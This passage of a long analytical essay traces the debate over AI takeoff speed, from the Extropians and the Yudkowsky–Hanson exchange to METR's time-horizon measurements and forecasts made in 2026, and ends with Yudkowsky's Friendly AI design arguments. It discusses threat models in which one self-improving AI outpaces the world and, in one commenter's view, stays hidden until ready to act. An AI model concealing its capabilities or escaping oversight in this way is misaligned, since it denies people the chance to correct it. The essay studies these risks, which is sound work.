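Yudkowsky had changed his usage by 2008. In his post *Hard Takeoff*, he called recursive self-improvement the biggest factor in a hard takeoff but "nowhere near" the only one. He shortened the prediction to "AI go FOOM", and "foom" became a synonym for hard takeoff. He now distinguished hard from soft takeoff mainly by comparing the AI's pace with that of people. He expected an AI either to be so slow that it was effectively stuck or to improve too fast for people to follow. A soft takeoff would require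 a pace within the narrow "keyhole" between the two.

Commenters on the post disagreed about what he was predicting. One wrote that a hard takeoff meant "foom without warning", and that if the AI first had to become good enough to rewrite an AI textbook, people might have years or decades of warning. Another doubted that people could react even if the takeoff lasted six months, because the AI could probably stay hidden until it was ready to act. A third objected that a growth rate can take any value, so there is no natural line between fast and slow. The first two comments suggest the length of a takeoff matters less than whether anyone would notice it in time.

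In Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson that year, the main disagreement was over whether one project would pull ahead. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, notes that both men expected very fast change eventually. Yudkowsky thought it would be sudden and driven by self-improvement in one place, while Hanson expected it to be more gradual and to involve much more of the world. Calling Hanson's view a "slow takeoff" is misleading, since he thought the world economy might come to double within months.

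Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) went back to the clock. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, gives his three categories for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence:

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days.

The thirty-year machine has a slow takeoff under this scheme, and the other two cases are moderate. The categories are clear, except that they omit takeoffs lasting a few weeks, but they deal only with duration. Goertzel's later term "semihard takeoff", for something between hard and soft, also suggests that two categories were too few.

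In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" by its effect on the economy. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If output doubles within a year without that earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff is fast.

This kind of slow takeoff can still be very quick. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, roughly six times as fast as the world economy has grown in recent decades. Christiano also expected growth to keep accelerating. If, for example, output doubled in four years, then in one year, then in six months, then in three months and so on, all the doublings after the one-year doubling would fit into one more year, and the whole series would take six years. A takeoff of that length would count as moderate in Bostrom's scheme.

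Christiano's takeoff is "slow" because large effects appear before growth reaches its highest speeds. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that people would then see an AI revolution under way while they still had time to prepare. The definition works less well for an AI that its owners keep secret, which could become superhuman over ten years without visibly affecting output. Christiano's test wouldn't detect that takeoff until it was over.

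By 2024 some people wanted to drop the word "slow". A LessWrong post titled *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead, with "hard" and "soft" as acceptable alternatives. It argued that in a smooth takeoff, people use AI in AI development early, so superhuman AI may arrive sooner than in a sharp one. It also warned that policymakers who heard "slow" were likely to confuse the smoothness of progress with the time remaining.

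Usage of these terms was still unsettled in 2025 and 2026. AISafety.info warns that different people have used them with overlapping and sometimes changing meanings. It defines a hard takeoff as a transition to superintelligence that happens "quickly and suddenly instead of gradually". The published method fits this definition well, but the thirty-year machine doesn't. The chip owner is difficult to classify because its models improve quickly but not suddenly.

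AISafety.info adds that a hard takeoff doesn't require recursive self-improvement, and that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvements by people may produce large enough leaps first. This almost reverses his 2001 definition, under which an AI that people had made superhuman would not have had a hard takeoff.

Writers for a general audience often use these terms to refer only to speed. Shapiro, in *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, describes a fast takeoff as a change from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence in days or even hours. He credits Yudkowsky with coining "fast takeoff" in the early 2000s. That may be true of the exact phrase, but the idea is older, since Vinge was already writing about a "very hard takeoff" in 1998.

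### When a takeoff comes and how long it lasts

The date of a takeoff is separate from its duration. A takeoff could begin as early as 2030 and still last fifty years. Bostrom made this distinction in 2003, when he wrote that reaching human-level AI might take quite a while but that the final stage could still be swift.

Vinge's 1993 window of 2005 to 2030 is also only about the date. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that he stood by the window and still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the fairly near future. He was right that the Singularity wouldn't come before 2005, and at the end of 2026 the window had a few years left. He also predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. That prediction is harder to judge, because people might have had powerful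 enough computers without knowing how to use them, but nobody had created a superhuman AI by then.

Yudkowsky's dates began partly as goals. In September 1999, he estimated that AI researchers would take until 2020 if he wasn't "running things", and said he would like to have it done by 2005. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he proposed a target of 2010, or preferably 2005, and explained that he was describing how to change the future, not predicting it.

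By January 2001 he was more willing to predict. Jim Fehlinger, a subscriber to the Extropians list, had noticed the expected date move from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008, before he had even paid off his mortgage. Yudkowsky told him not to rely on escaping the mortgage, because the range "still goes up to 2020". But he thought 2025 was now "ridiculously far" beyond the point at which he expected the Singularity. He gave several reasons for the change:

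- He believed he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers.
- He had reduced his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. He thought the brain needed so much parallel hardware mainly because its neurons were slow.
- Nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, and so, to a lesser extent, had cognitive science and commercial AI.
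- He had stopped asking how absurd it was to expect a pension and had started asking when he would need to act if he wanted to do something before the Singularity.

The last of these is a reason to plan for an early date, but it isn't evidence that the date will be early.

In the same year, Yudkowsky's institute guessed that its AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* as a fairly clear-cut failure, although he acknowledges that he picked examples that reflect badly on Yudkowsky. The institute had called it only a guess, but it was wrong. Every AI in 2020 was still infrahuman, and the institute had not built a seed AI. The low estimate of computing power also looks poor, since huge amounts of it were central to AI's actual progress. None of this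 shows how long a takeoff would last, because no takeoff had begun by 2020.

Goertzel, like Yudkowsky, considered a hard takeoff plausible, but he placed the Singularity at least thirty years after Yudkowsky's most likely dates. In 2002 he wrote that if current trends in various technologies continued, some kind of Singularity would arrive around 2040 to 2060.

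## Why some expected hours and others decades

On 7 September 1998, early in the Extropians' discussion of Vinge's essay, Hanson argued that the central issue was timing. He thought most people would accept that superhuman AI might transform the world beyond recognition if humanity kept improving its technology for another billion years. But Vinge expected the first superhuman AI within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that. He had allowed that it might be slower, but Hanson wanted an argument for the fast version.

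The two sides disagreed about what would limit the speed of progress. Those who expected hours or days thought research moves as fast as the researchers think, and that machines would think much faster than people. The others expected decades because they thought research also has to wait for things that no amount of thinking can speed up.

### Thinking and waiting

The case for a fast transition rests on three differences between computers and people. Transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train an engineer, but only minutes to copy a program. And there may already be enough spare computing power for many copies to start work at once.

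Those who expected a slow transition argued that cells in a laboratory grow at the same rate however clever the biologist is, and that a chip factory takes years to build. A mind also has to learn from events that happen at their own pace. Any inventor depends on suppliers, customers and investors, most of whom would still work at human speed.

Suppose a project needs ten years of thinking and six months of experiments. A mind that thinks a thousand times as fast finishes the thinking in under four days and then waits six months for the results, so the project takes about a twentieth of the original time. Making the mind another thousand times faster saves less than four more days. A proof in pure mathematics, which needs no experiments, would be finished a thousand times faster with each speedup. A takeoff in hours is therefore plausible only if an AI can become superhuman almost entirely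 by thinking and by rewriting its own software.

### Max More's doubt and Yudkowsky's reply

Max More of the Extropy Institute was one of the thirteen people who sent Hanson comments on Vinge's idea. He was sure that someone would eventually build a human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically, or that everything would then change within weeks.

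Max More pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not yet used it to raise human intelligence to a higher level. He saw no reason why AIs of the same ability should do better. A single AI might think much faster than a single person, but people can get a similar effect by dividing a problem among many researchers. The AI would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

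More also expected a superintelligence to have limited effects at first, because it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved, since they had to reorganise their work to benefit. He predicted a surge in progress, but nothing close to a vertical curve.

Vinge replied that he still expected the transition to be "superfast", though he hoped for a slow one because it would be "ever so much safer". The fuller answer came from Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, who called More's doubt the best objection anyone had raised. He described an AI's progress in terms of three quantities:

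- Power is the amount of computing the AI has available. In the short run it is fixed, or at least has a definite maximum.
- Intelligence is what the AI can do with that power.
- Efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets from a given amount of power.

A more intelligent AI can optimise its own code better, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent again. If the gains shrink towards nothing, the AI is stuck at a "bottleneck". If each gain leads to another large enough to keep the process going, the AI has reached what he called the "Transcend Point".

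Yudkowsky expected the main bottleneck to come well before human level, when the AI has to understand its own architecture. Until then it can only tune the parts it has, and he cited Eurisko's inability to program new domains as a precedent. Once it understands its architecture, it can design new parts. He estimated that there would be "a bottleneck followed by a sharp snap upwards", with the snap beginning below human level and rapidly passing it.

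He answered More's point about human researchers by noting that a genetically directed process, not the person, wires the human brain, and that this process is much less intelligent than the person it produces. That humans haven't made themselves smarter is therefore poor evidence about a mind that can edit itself. But he conceded that More could be right. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, so anyone guessing where AIs would stall "could do worse" than to guess that level.

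He then showed how the available hardware could lead to either result. Suppose the first crude AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a brain. If it becomes as efficient as a brain, its old abilities take up only 1% of its hardware, and it can use the other 99% to go further. Or suppose human programmers are more efficient than evolution, and their AI reaches human-equivalent ability on a tenth of a brain's computing power, with no hardware to spare. Such an AI might stay at human level through two or three further doublings of computing power, though he thought ten years was the upper limit.

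This is a better argument than his 1996 series because it gives a reason for a sudden jump that doesn't depend on anyone building faster chips. But it makes the speed depend on how wasteful the first AI is, which nobody could know in 1998. It also leaves out the time and resources the AI would need for experiments to find out whether a change had worked, so Yudkowsky didn't answer More's remark about waiting for results. Developers in the 2020s often could not tell how good a new design for a large model was until they had trained it, which could take weeks or months on thousands of chips.

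### Hanson's economic objections

Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up in step with the processors that produce it, and he thought there were two counterexamples in history. Growth had sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although human brains ran no faster. During the twentieth century, computer processors had become vastly faster, but growth had hardly changed.

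He also argued that a single improvement in intelligence would raise output once but not make it grow faster afterwards. If calculation accounted for a tenth of the cost of everything the world produces and then became free, the same resources would produce about 11% more. Growth would then continue at its old rate, because the other nine tenths would cost as much as before.

Hal Finney defended Vinge in one of the posts that he and colleagues collected from the discussion. He thought computers might have had little effect on growth only because they still supplied so little of the world's thinking. If their total power kept growing, it would exceed that of all human brains within a few decades and might eventually be a billion times greater. If computers also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might rise by a similar factor. Hanson replied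 that this was a plausible way to think about growth, but that even if computers dominated the economy and kept improving at their current rate, output might double every two years. He wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge.

Finney also imagined "social shear", in which laboratories would produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate of absorption had long limited growth.

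Finney had the stronger argument about processors, since computers couldn't have done much for growth while people still did nearly all the thinking. Hanson's one-off jump is harder to dismiss, but it applies to a single improvement. If AIs improve repeatedly, output jumps repeatedly, and the question becomes how often. Hanson himself allowed for spurts of growth once people could copy minds and no longer had to wait for a new generation of workers to grow up, so he wasn't simply predicting slow growth. An economy that doubles every two years grows by 41% a year, which no large country has sustained.

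### Would a superintelligence need time to mature?

In May 2003 Hibbard expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, partly because difficult technical problems would remain and partly because intelligence has to learn before it reaches its potential. Applying intelligence well, which he said we might call wisdom, requires many fine value judgements that a mind can learn only from experience. Humans need decades for this. A superintelligent machine might learn faster but might also need much more experience, just as higher animals generally take longer to mature than lower ones.

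The comparison with animals is weak. Each young animal has to learn for itself, but one AI can learn something and pass it to every copy. An AI can also learn quickly from experience that people have already written down. Companies have trained language models within months on more text than a person could read in thousands of years. Hibbard's point is stronger for judgements that depend on slow consequences, such as whether a line of research was worth pursuing. A thousand copies can watch a thousand projects at once, but they still have to wait ten years to see how a ten-year project turns out.

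### Machines that climb with the hardware

Another group of writers expected AI to rise gradually because they thought hardware would set its pace. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the most detailed forecast of this kind, in a 1998 paper and the book *Robot* that followed. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because researchers knew roughly what it computes:

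1. A computer would need about a billion instructions a second to detect edges and motion as well as a human retina does.
2. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the part of the retina that does this processing.
3. If the rest of the brain works about as efficiently, matching it takes roughly 100 trillion (10<sup>14</sup>) instructions a second.

He applied the same rule to animals, and expected robots to reach the level of a lizard by about 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. The lizard-level robots would follow fixed programs, the mouse-level ones would learn from reward and punishment, the monkey-level ones would rehearse actions in a simulated world, and the human-level ones would reason abstractly. Computing power had to grow a thousandfold in the twenty years from mouse to human, doubling every two years.

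Vinge counted Moravec's view of the future as a soft takeoff. Moravec expected machines to surpass people eventually, but only after people had lived with steadily more capable robots for thirty years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar scale of insect, mouse and human brains in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He estimated the human brain at 20 million billion (2×10<sup>16</sup>) calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He still expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2020, because he thought the doubling time for computing per dollar was getting shorter. He expected machines to pass as human in conversation by 2029, and in a 2005 book he dated the Singularity to 2045, sixteen years after that milestone.

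Bostrom used estimates of the brain's computing power to argue for a shorter timeline, concluding in a 1998 paper that superhuman AI would probably arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He multiplied the number of neurons (10<sup>11</sup>) by about 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and five bits a signal, and got roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. He took Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> as the lower bound. If Moore's law held, the best computers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

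Bostrom then gave a reason to expect little delay after human-level AI. Even if nobody improved the software, new hardware would make the same AI twice as fast after about 18 months, and a few more doublings would make it superhuman in speed. AIs that helped design better AIs would shorten the delay further. Bostrom therefore expected the first superhuman AI within a few years of human level at most, based on the same steady hardware trend from which Moravec had projected a thirty-year climb.

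All three depended on someone finding the right software soon after the hardware was ready. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, doubted this. If researchers could model a small insect's intelligence, he wrote, a million times more speed and memory would give them only a large number of very fast insects. Vinge had a similar worry, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Perhaps the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, and large projects keep failing because of their complexity. He suggested watching how people built large systems. He would bet on failure if they kept to deterministic software engineering, but thought the Singularity was probably on its way if they turned to unpredictable, "biological" methods.

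The hardware forecasts were largely accurate. The fastest supercomputers passed Bostrom's lower figure in 2005 and his upper figure in 2018, both within the date ranges he gave. Kurzweil was too optimistic about price, since $1,000 in 2019 bought at most about a hundredth of the computing power he had predicted. Developers also adopted the kind of methods Vinge described. They train neural networks on examples and can't fully predict what the networks will do.

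Moravec's ladder of animals was a poor forecast of the order in which AI would gain skills. In 2020 language models could write fluent essays, while no robot could find its way around a cluttered house as well as a mouse. It is odd that he put the animal skills first, because he had observed in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers reason like adults than perceive and move like small children. By 2018 at least one machine had matched the brain's computing power by every estimate given here, but AI was still far below human level.

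### One project or the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. This time they argued mainly about whether one project would pull ahead or many would advance together. Yudkowsky thought one AI, perhaps built by a small team, might go from unimpressive to more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

Hanson's best argument came from economic history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to weeks or months. But no single village or factory had taken over the world in the earlier jumps. Innovations leaked, people copied them, and those who traded did better than those who tried to do everything themselves. He saw no reason for AI to be different,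 since he thought intelligence consists mostly of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which no small project could produce alone.

Yudkowsky replied that two or three past transitions were too few to establish a rule, and that none of them had changed the brains doing the inventing, so an AI that rewrote its own thinking would be a new kind of cause. Hanson answered that this novelty made him distrust the argument. He said economists had tested their ideas on many past innovations, while Yudkowsky was relying on abstract ideas, such as recursion, that nobody had tested against data.

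Yudkowsky supported his view by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Their brains have much the same parts, and the human brain is only about three or four times as large, yet chimpanzees have no share in human technology and can't trade for it. He concluded that a modest change in design can produce an overwhelming advantage that doesn't spread to others. Hanson attributed the human advantage to culture. Once humans could share what they learned, innovations accumulated over thousands of generations, so he thought the example supported widespread sharing.

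They also disagreed over whether AIs could trade skills. Yudkowsky thought a skill learned by one AI would be useless to another with a different architecture, much as one person's memories can't be plugged into another person's brain. Hanson expected common standards to develop, because AIs that could share improvements would outperform those that couldn't. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, had raised the underlying question in 1998 when he asked how large a group has to be to keep developing technology indefinitely without outside help. He guessed that the answer lay between a small nation and the entire world economy. One company might be large enough if an AI can copy itself into a million specialists.

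So far, the evidence supports Hanson on this point. In September 2026 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were two points apart on Epoch's index. Methods spread through published papers and staff who changed jobs, and developers could train one model on another's written output even when the designs differed. No unknown small team suddenly took the lead, because training the best models cost far more than such a team could raise.

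Hanson was less successful in predicting what AI would be like. He expected copies of human brains to arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, and he expected AI to need many separately built skills. The systems of the 2020s learned a wide range of skills through one general method, which is nearer to what Yudkowsky thought possible. No AI has yet been able to improve itself without people, so neither man's prediction about what happens after that point has been tested.

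### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of AI's progress over these years comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AIs a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. An AI's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. METR assumes that success becomes less likely as the logarithm of the human time increases, so the chance of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t* is

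p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how sharply success falls off on longer tasks. A horizon of four hours doesn't mean the AI works for four hours, or that it can replace a person for that long. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about fourteen and a half hours, and later revised the estimate to about twelve. The model's 80% horizon was only about one hour.

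GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, has one of at least 16 hours. The horizon therefore grew more than 270-fold in three years, doubling every four and a half months or less. METR (2026) calculated a similar doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023.

The rate depends heavily on the tasks. With METR's previous set, the same calculation gave 165 days. The change of tasks and testing software lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The earlier part of the rise since GPT-4 was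 therefore easier than it looks and the later part harder, because an AI could go from 3 minutes to 30 with a fairly small improvement but would need a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The measure also has a ceiling. To find the task length at which an AI fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the AI fails, and by early 2026 it had few that were long enough. METR regarded any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable, so the figure for Mythos is a lower bound. The same tasks could not have distinguished a model with a horizon of two days from one with a horizon of a month.

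METR revised its tests in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits Hibbard's expectation that judgement would come later than other abilities, but it doesn't show that the models lack judgement because they lack experience.

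Of the early predictions, the gradual climb that Moravec and Kurzweil expected looks most like the record up to 2026. Horizons grew for years with people in charge, and nobody observed the bottleneck and sudden snap that *Singularity Analysis* described. But the climb was much faster than Moravec and Kurzweil expected, because companies bought far more chips each year and researchers found better methods, so progress didn't have to wait for chips to get cheaper. The record also doesn't rule out a later snap, which Yudkowsky expected only after an AI understood its own architecture well enough to redesign it.

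### Twice the pace at one company

METR also spent eleven weeks investigating inside Anthropic whether AI is speeding up its own development. It published the results on 5 November 2026, and The Indian Express summarises them in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of Epoch's index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People still controlled the research and used the models mainly as assistants.

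In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive. That figure describes a recent model, while the 1.9 covers a whole year, but More would have expected a large gap between the two. If AI made half of the work twelve times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. However, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration from continuing. Outsiders can't fully check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

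The investigation also gives some idea of how long a generation of models takes, since Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, a month or more apart. As long as each improvement requires a new training run, a takeoff can't happen within hours. But an AI that could make itself much more capable by changing the software around it, or by using its existing chips better, wouldn't have to wait for a training run. The unreleased models also slightly weaken Hanson's case, because a company that keeps its best models for its own research could gain a lead that outsiders don't see.

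Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such measures exaggerate what AI can do. He compares them with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks are messier. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. The completion rates OpenAI published for October imply a 50% horizon of around two or three hours for its agents, several times shorter than the 16 hours METR had measured for a rival's model in March. The comparison is rough, partly because any human intervention counts as a failure. But work inside an AI company is closer to what self-improvement would require than test tasks are.

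### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, is the best-known source of fast forecasts. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, an AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. Those nine months are far longer than the hours some Extropians imagined and far shorter than Moravec's decades. The group's members later moved their own estimates beyond 2027, but in an April 2026 update Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead still used a short doubling time of four to four and a half months for METR's time horizons.

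The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published much later dates in June 2026. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the forecasters. The institute set a high standard, since the AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also warned that, judging by recent benchmarks, the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

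These forecasts predict a date, not the length of a takeoff. But by 2026, AI had already passed most people at some kinds of office work. If it doesn't surpass strong professionals at every kind until 2050, Hall's diahuman phase will have lasted well over twenty years, close to the slowest of the early accounts.

The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic. thezvi takes that report to mean that AI research is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, and that on a naive extrapolation full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Naam thinks the same scenario greatly overestimates AI, and that the gap between it and reality is widening. They can disagree so sharply because thezvi looks at how fast benchmark scores rise, while Naam looks at how much real work AI finishes alone. The scenario's forecast for September 2027 could help settle the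 disagreement. By then, its leading company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, about fifty times the normal pace. To keep up, Anthropic would have to go from roughly twice its old pace to fifty times that old pace in under a year.

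## Which systems short of human level needed safety work

If an AI might become superhuman within hours, its developers have to finish the safety work before the takeoff starts, while the system may still be far below human level. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky extended this reasoning and asked for safeguards even in programs with no general intelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI" for AI that keeps benefiting people, and doesn't harm them, through any amount of self-improvement. He applied it to every system that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and to whatever that system might later become. He therefore rejected safeguards that rely on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false, because they might work well for a while and then fail completely.

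His argument for starting with primitive systems runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an AI can take off depends on how much computing power it has and how good it is at rewriting its own code.
2. Neither of these has anything to do with how much its programmers have taught it about human welfare.
3. So an AI could become able to take off while it still knows nothing about human welfare.
4. Once it is superhuman, its programmers can no longer add what is missing.
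5. So they have to do the safety work before a takeoff becomes possible, however unintelligent the AI still is.

Faster computers make this more pressing because they lower the intelligence an AI needs to take off. The claim that programmers can't add anything later is the most open to doubt. It is convincing if the takeoff lasts an afternoon, but less so if it lasts several years and the AI still needs people for most of that time.

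### Two kinds of caution

Yudkowsky had compared forecasters and designers to the people who estimate a toll bridge's revenue and the people who build it. He set out in a table what a cautious person in each role should assume about AI. In plainer words, it comes to this:

| Question | Cautious forecast | Cautious design |
|---|---|---|
| How does the AI improve? | Slowly, with help from people or practice in the real world | Rapidly and by itself, perhaps with no help or practice |
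| How able must it be to take off? | Close to human-equivalent | It needs no general intelligence |
| How long does the takeoff last? | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| What must its Friendliness survive? | Small changes to its mind | Drastic changes to its mind |
| How powerful is it? | It has to work with people inside the existing economy | It has advanced nanotechnology of its own and doesn't need people |
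| What if something goes wrong? | Someone can switch off the first version | The first version must make no error that people can't undo |

A designer who relied on the forecaster's column would build an AI that is safe only if nothing surprising happens.

Even the cautious forecast allows only months or years, so neither column includes Moravec's decades. The design column wasn't purely a safety margin, since Yudkowsky said he considered an extremely rapid takeoff the most likely outcome. He didn't say the same about a takeoff without general intelligence.

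People can accept this kind of argument without agreeing about speed. In October 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel seemed to expect a Friendly AI to grow more intelligent slowly, within a human economy. He hoped to persuade Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons to overdesign. First, an AI that stays Friendly when it has advanced nanotechnology will probably stay Friendly when it runs a city's traffic lights, but the reverse may not hold, just as a bridge built for minivans may not carry a tank. Second, a superhuman AI would affect billions of people, while a traffic system affects a few million. By simple arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of a superhuman AI therefore matters as much as the certainty of a traffic system. He didn't fully accept this kind of arithmetic, but he thought the point was valid.

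The comparison with bridges doesn't settle how much caution is enough, because engineers know roughly how heavy a truck can be and nobody knew the equivalent for AI. Yudkowsky admitted that designers can always make their assumptions so cautious that the problem has no solution. If the system that takes off is stupid enough, he wrote, he wasn't sure that any programming or training could create something in it that would last.

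A designer who accepts every cautious assumption in the design column at once comes close to this point. An AI without general intelligence has no concept of a person. If it then redesigns itself completely within hours and nobody can correct it, the designer has almost nothing in it to make safe. The designer has to drop at least one of the assumptions, and it makes sense to drop the least likely, which requires the forecaster's probabilities after all.

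The effort a precaution takes also matters. Yudkowsky advised designers not to give up too soon on the cautious assumptions, because meeting them might take less work than they expected. That is good advice for a precaution that takes a day to program, since even a very small risk can justify it, but one that would delay a project by years needs better evidence. Goertzel later objected that "pointing out that something scary is possible" is very different from having an argument that it's likely. *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a post addressed to the Singularity Institute, quotes this remark and asks the institute to state its probabilities and how it arrived at them.

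### Eurisko and the burning atmosphere

Yudkowsky thought Lenat took "a real (albeit tiny) risk" when he first switched on Eurisko, a program that revised some of its own rules. Nothing like it had existed before, and nobody had shown that it couldn't take off. If it had taken off, nothing in its design would have guided what happened next.

Yudkowsky compared this to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and took the possibility seriously enough to calculate whether it could happen. As far as he knew, nobody had ever regarded Eurisko as a risk, and he found that disturbing.

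He reported that the physicists had allegedly put the chance of ignition at three in a million. The figure is doubtful, and seems to go back to a 1959 article in which the novelist Pearl Buck described an interview with the physicist Arthur Compton. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, in which three in a million is the highest risk Compton would have accepted, not his estimate of the risk. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Buck's figure as one in three million. It also reports that Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical physicists, replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition.

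The calculation itself is better established. For the air to keep burning, nuclear fusion would have to heat it faster than it lost energy. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller found that the losses are always greater, according to Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which carry energy away because the atmosphere is transparent to them. The three physicists also considered bombs far larger than any then planned, and found that another effect would still prevent a chain reaction. They left open a distant possibility that air might burn in some less simple way.

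Yudkowsky wrote that "an essentially similar set of calculations" might be said to apply to Eurisko. The comparison is weakest here, because nobody had made such calculations. The physicists had measurements and well-tested theory, so they could choose pessimistic values for the uncertain quantities and still find a margin of safety. Nobody could do this for a self-improving program, because nobody knew how much one improvement helped to produce the next. People knew only that Eurisko had run for years without taking off. The physicists' result covered every bomb up to a certain size, but Eurisko's failure to take off is weak evidence of how a different program would behave, or even the same program on a much faster computer.

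He was also a little unfair to Lenat when he called the impossibility of a hard takeoff the "sole safeguard". Lenat checked the program regularly and would probably have noticed a gradual change, but his checks couldn't have stopped a takeoff that lasted an hour.

The comparison does at least support checking a new kind of experiment beforehand if its worst outcome would kill everyone, even when almost no one expects the check to find anything. Suppose the chance of that outcome was one in a million when Eurisko won its first tournament. About 4.5 billion people were alive then, so the expected loss would have been 4,500 lives, enough to justify a few weeks of someone's time. But without a calculation, one in a million is no better supported than one in a trillion.

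The worry lasted for years. In the online discussion *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, one commenter was glad Lenat's code wasn't public and thought rebuilding the program wouldn't benefit humanity.

### Safety one step ahead

Yudkowsky thought the amount of safety work should depend on the project. A non-profit research group that intended to create a superhuman AI, as his own institute did, should aim for "supersaturated Friendliness". This meant giving the AI as much of the safety design, and as much teaching about human welfare, as it was intelligent enough to represent usefully. The group should work at least two steps ahead of the point where each feature became unavoidable.

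He asked companies to do less safety work. The amount depended on how well their AI could improve itself, how intelligent it was and would probably become, and how much computing power it had. He accepted that a company wouldn't want its data-mining software to argue with the chief executive about layoffs. If a company seriously thought its AI might become superhuman, it should build each structural feature one step before the AI needed it. It should also do the easiest tenth of the work of teaching the AI, which he thought would give nine tenths of the benefit. He didn't expect any commercial system of 2001 to threaten humanity, and he mainly wanted companies to choose designs that they could make safe later.

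The requirements depended on particular abilities, not on a general level of intelligence:

| When the AI can | It needs |
|---|---|
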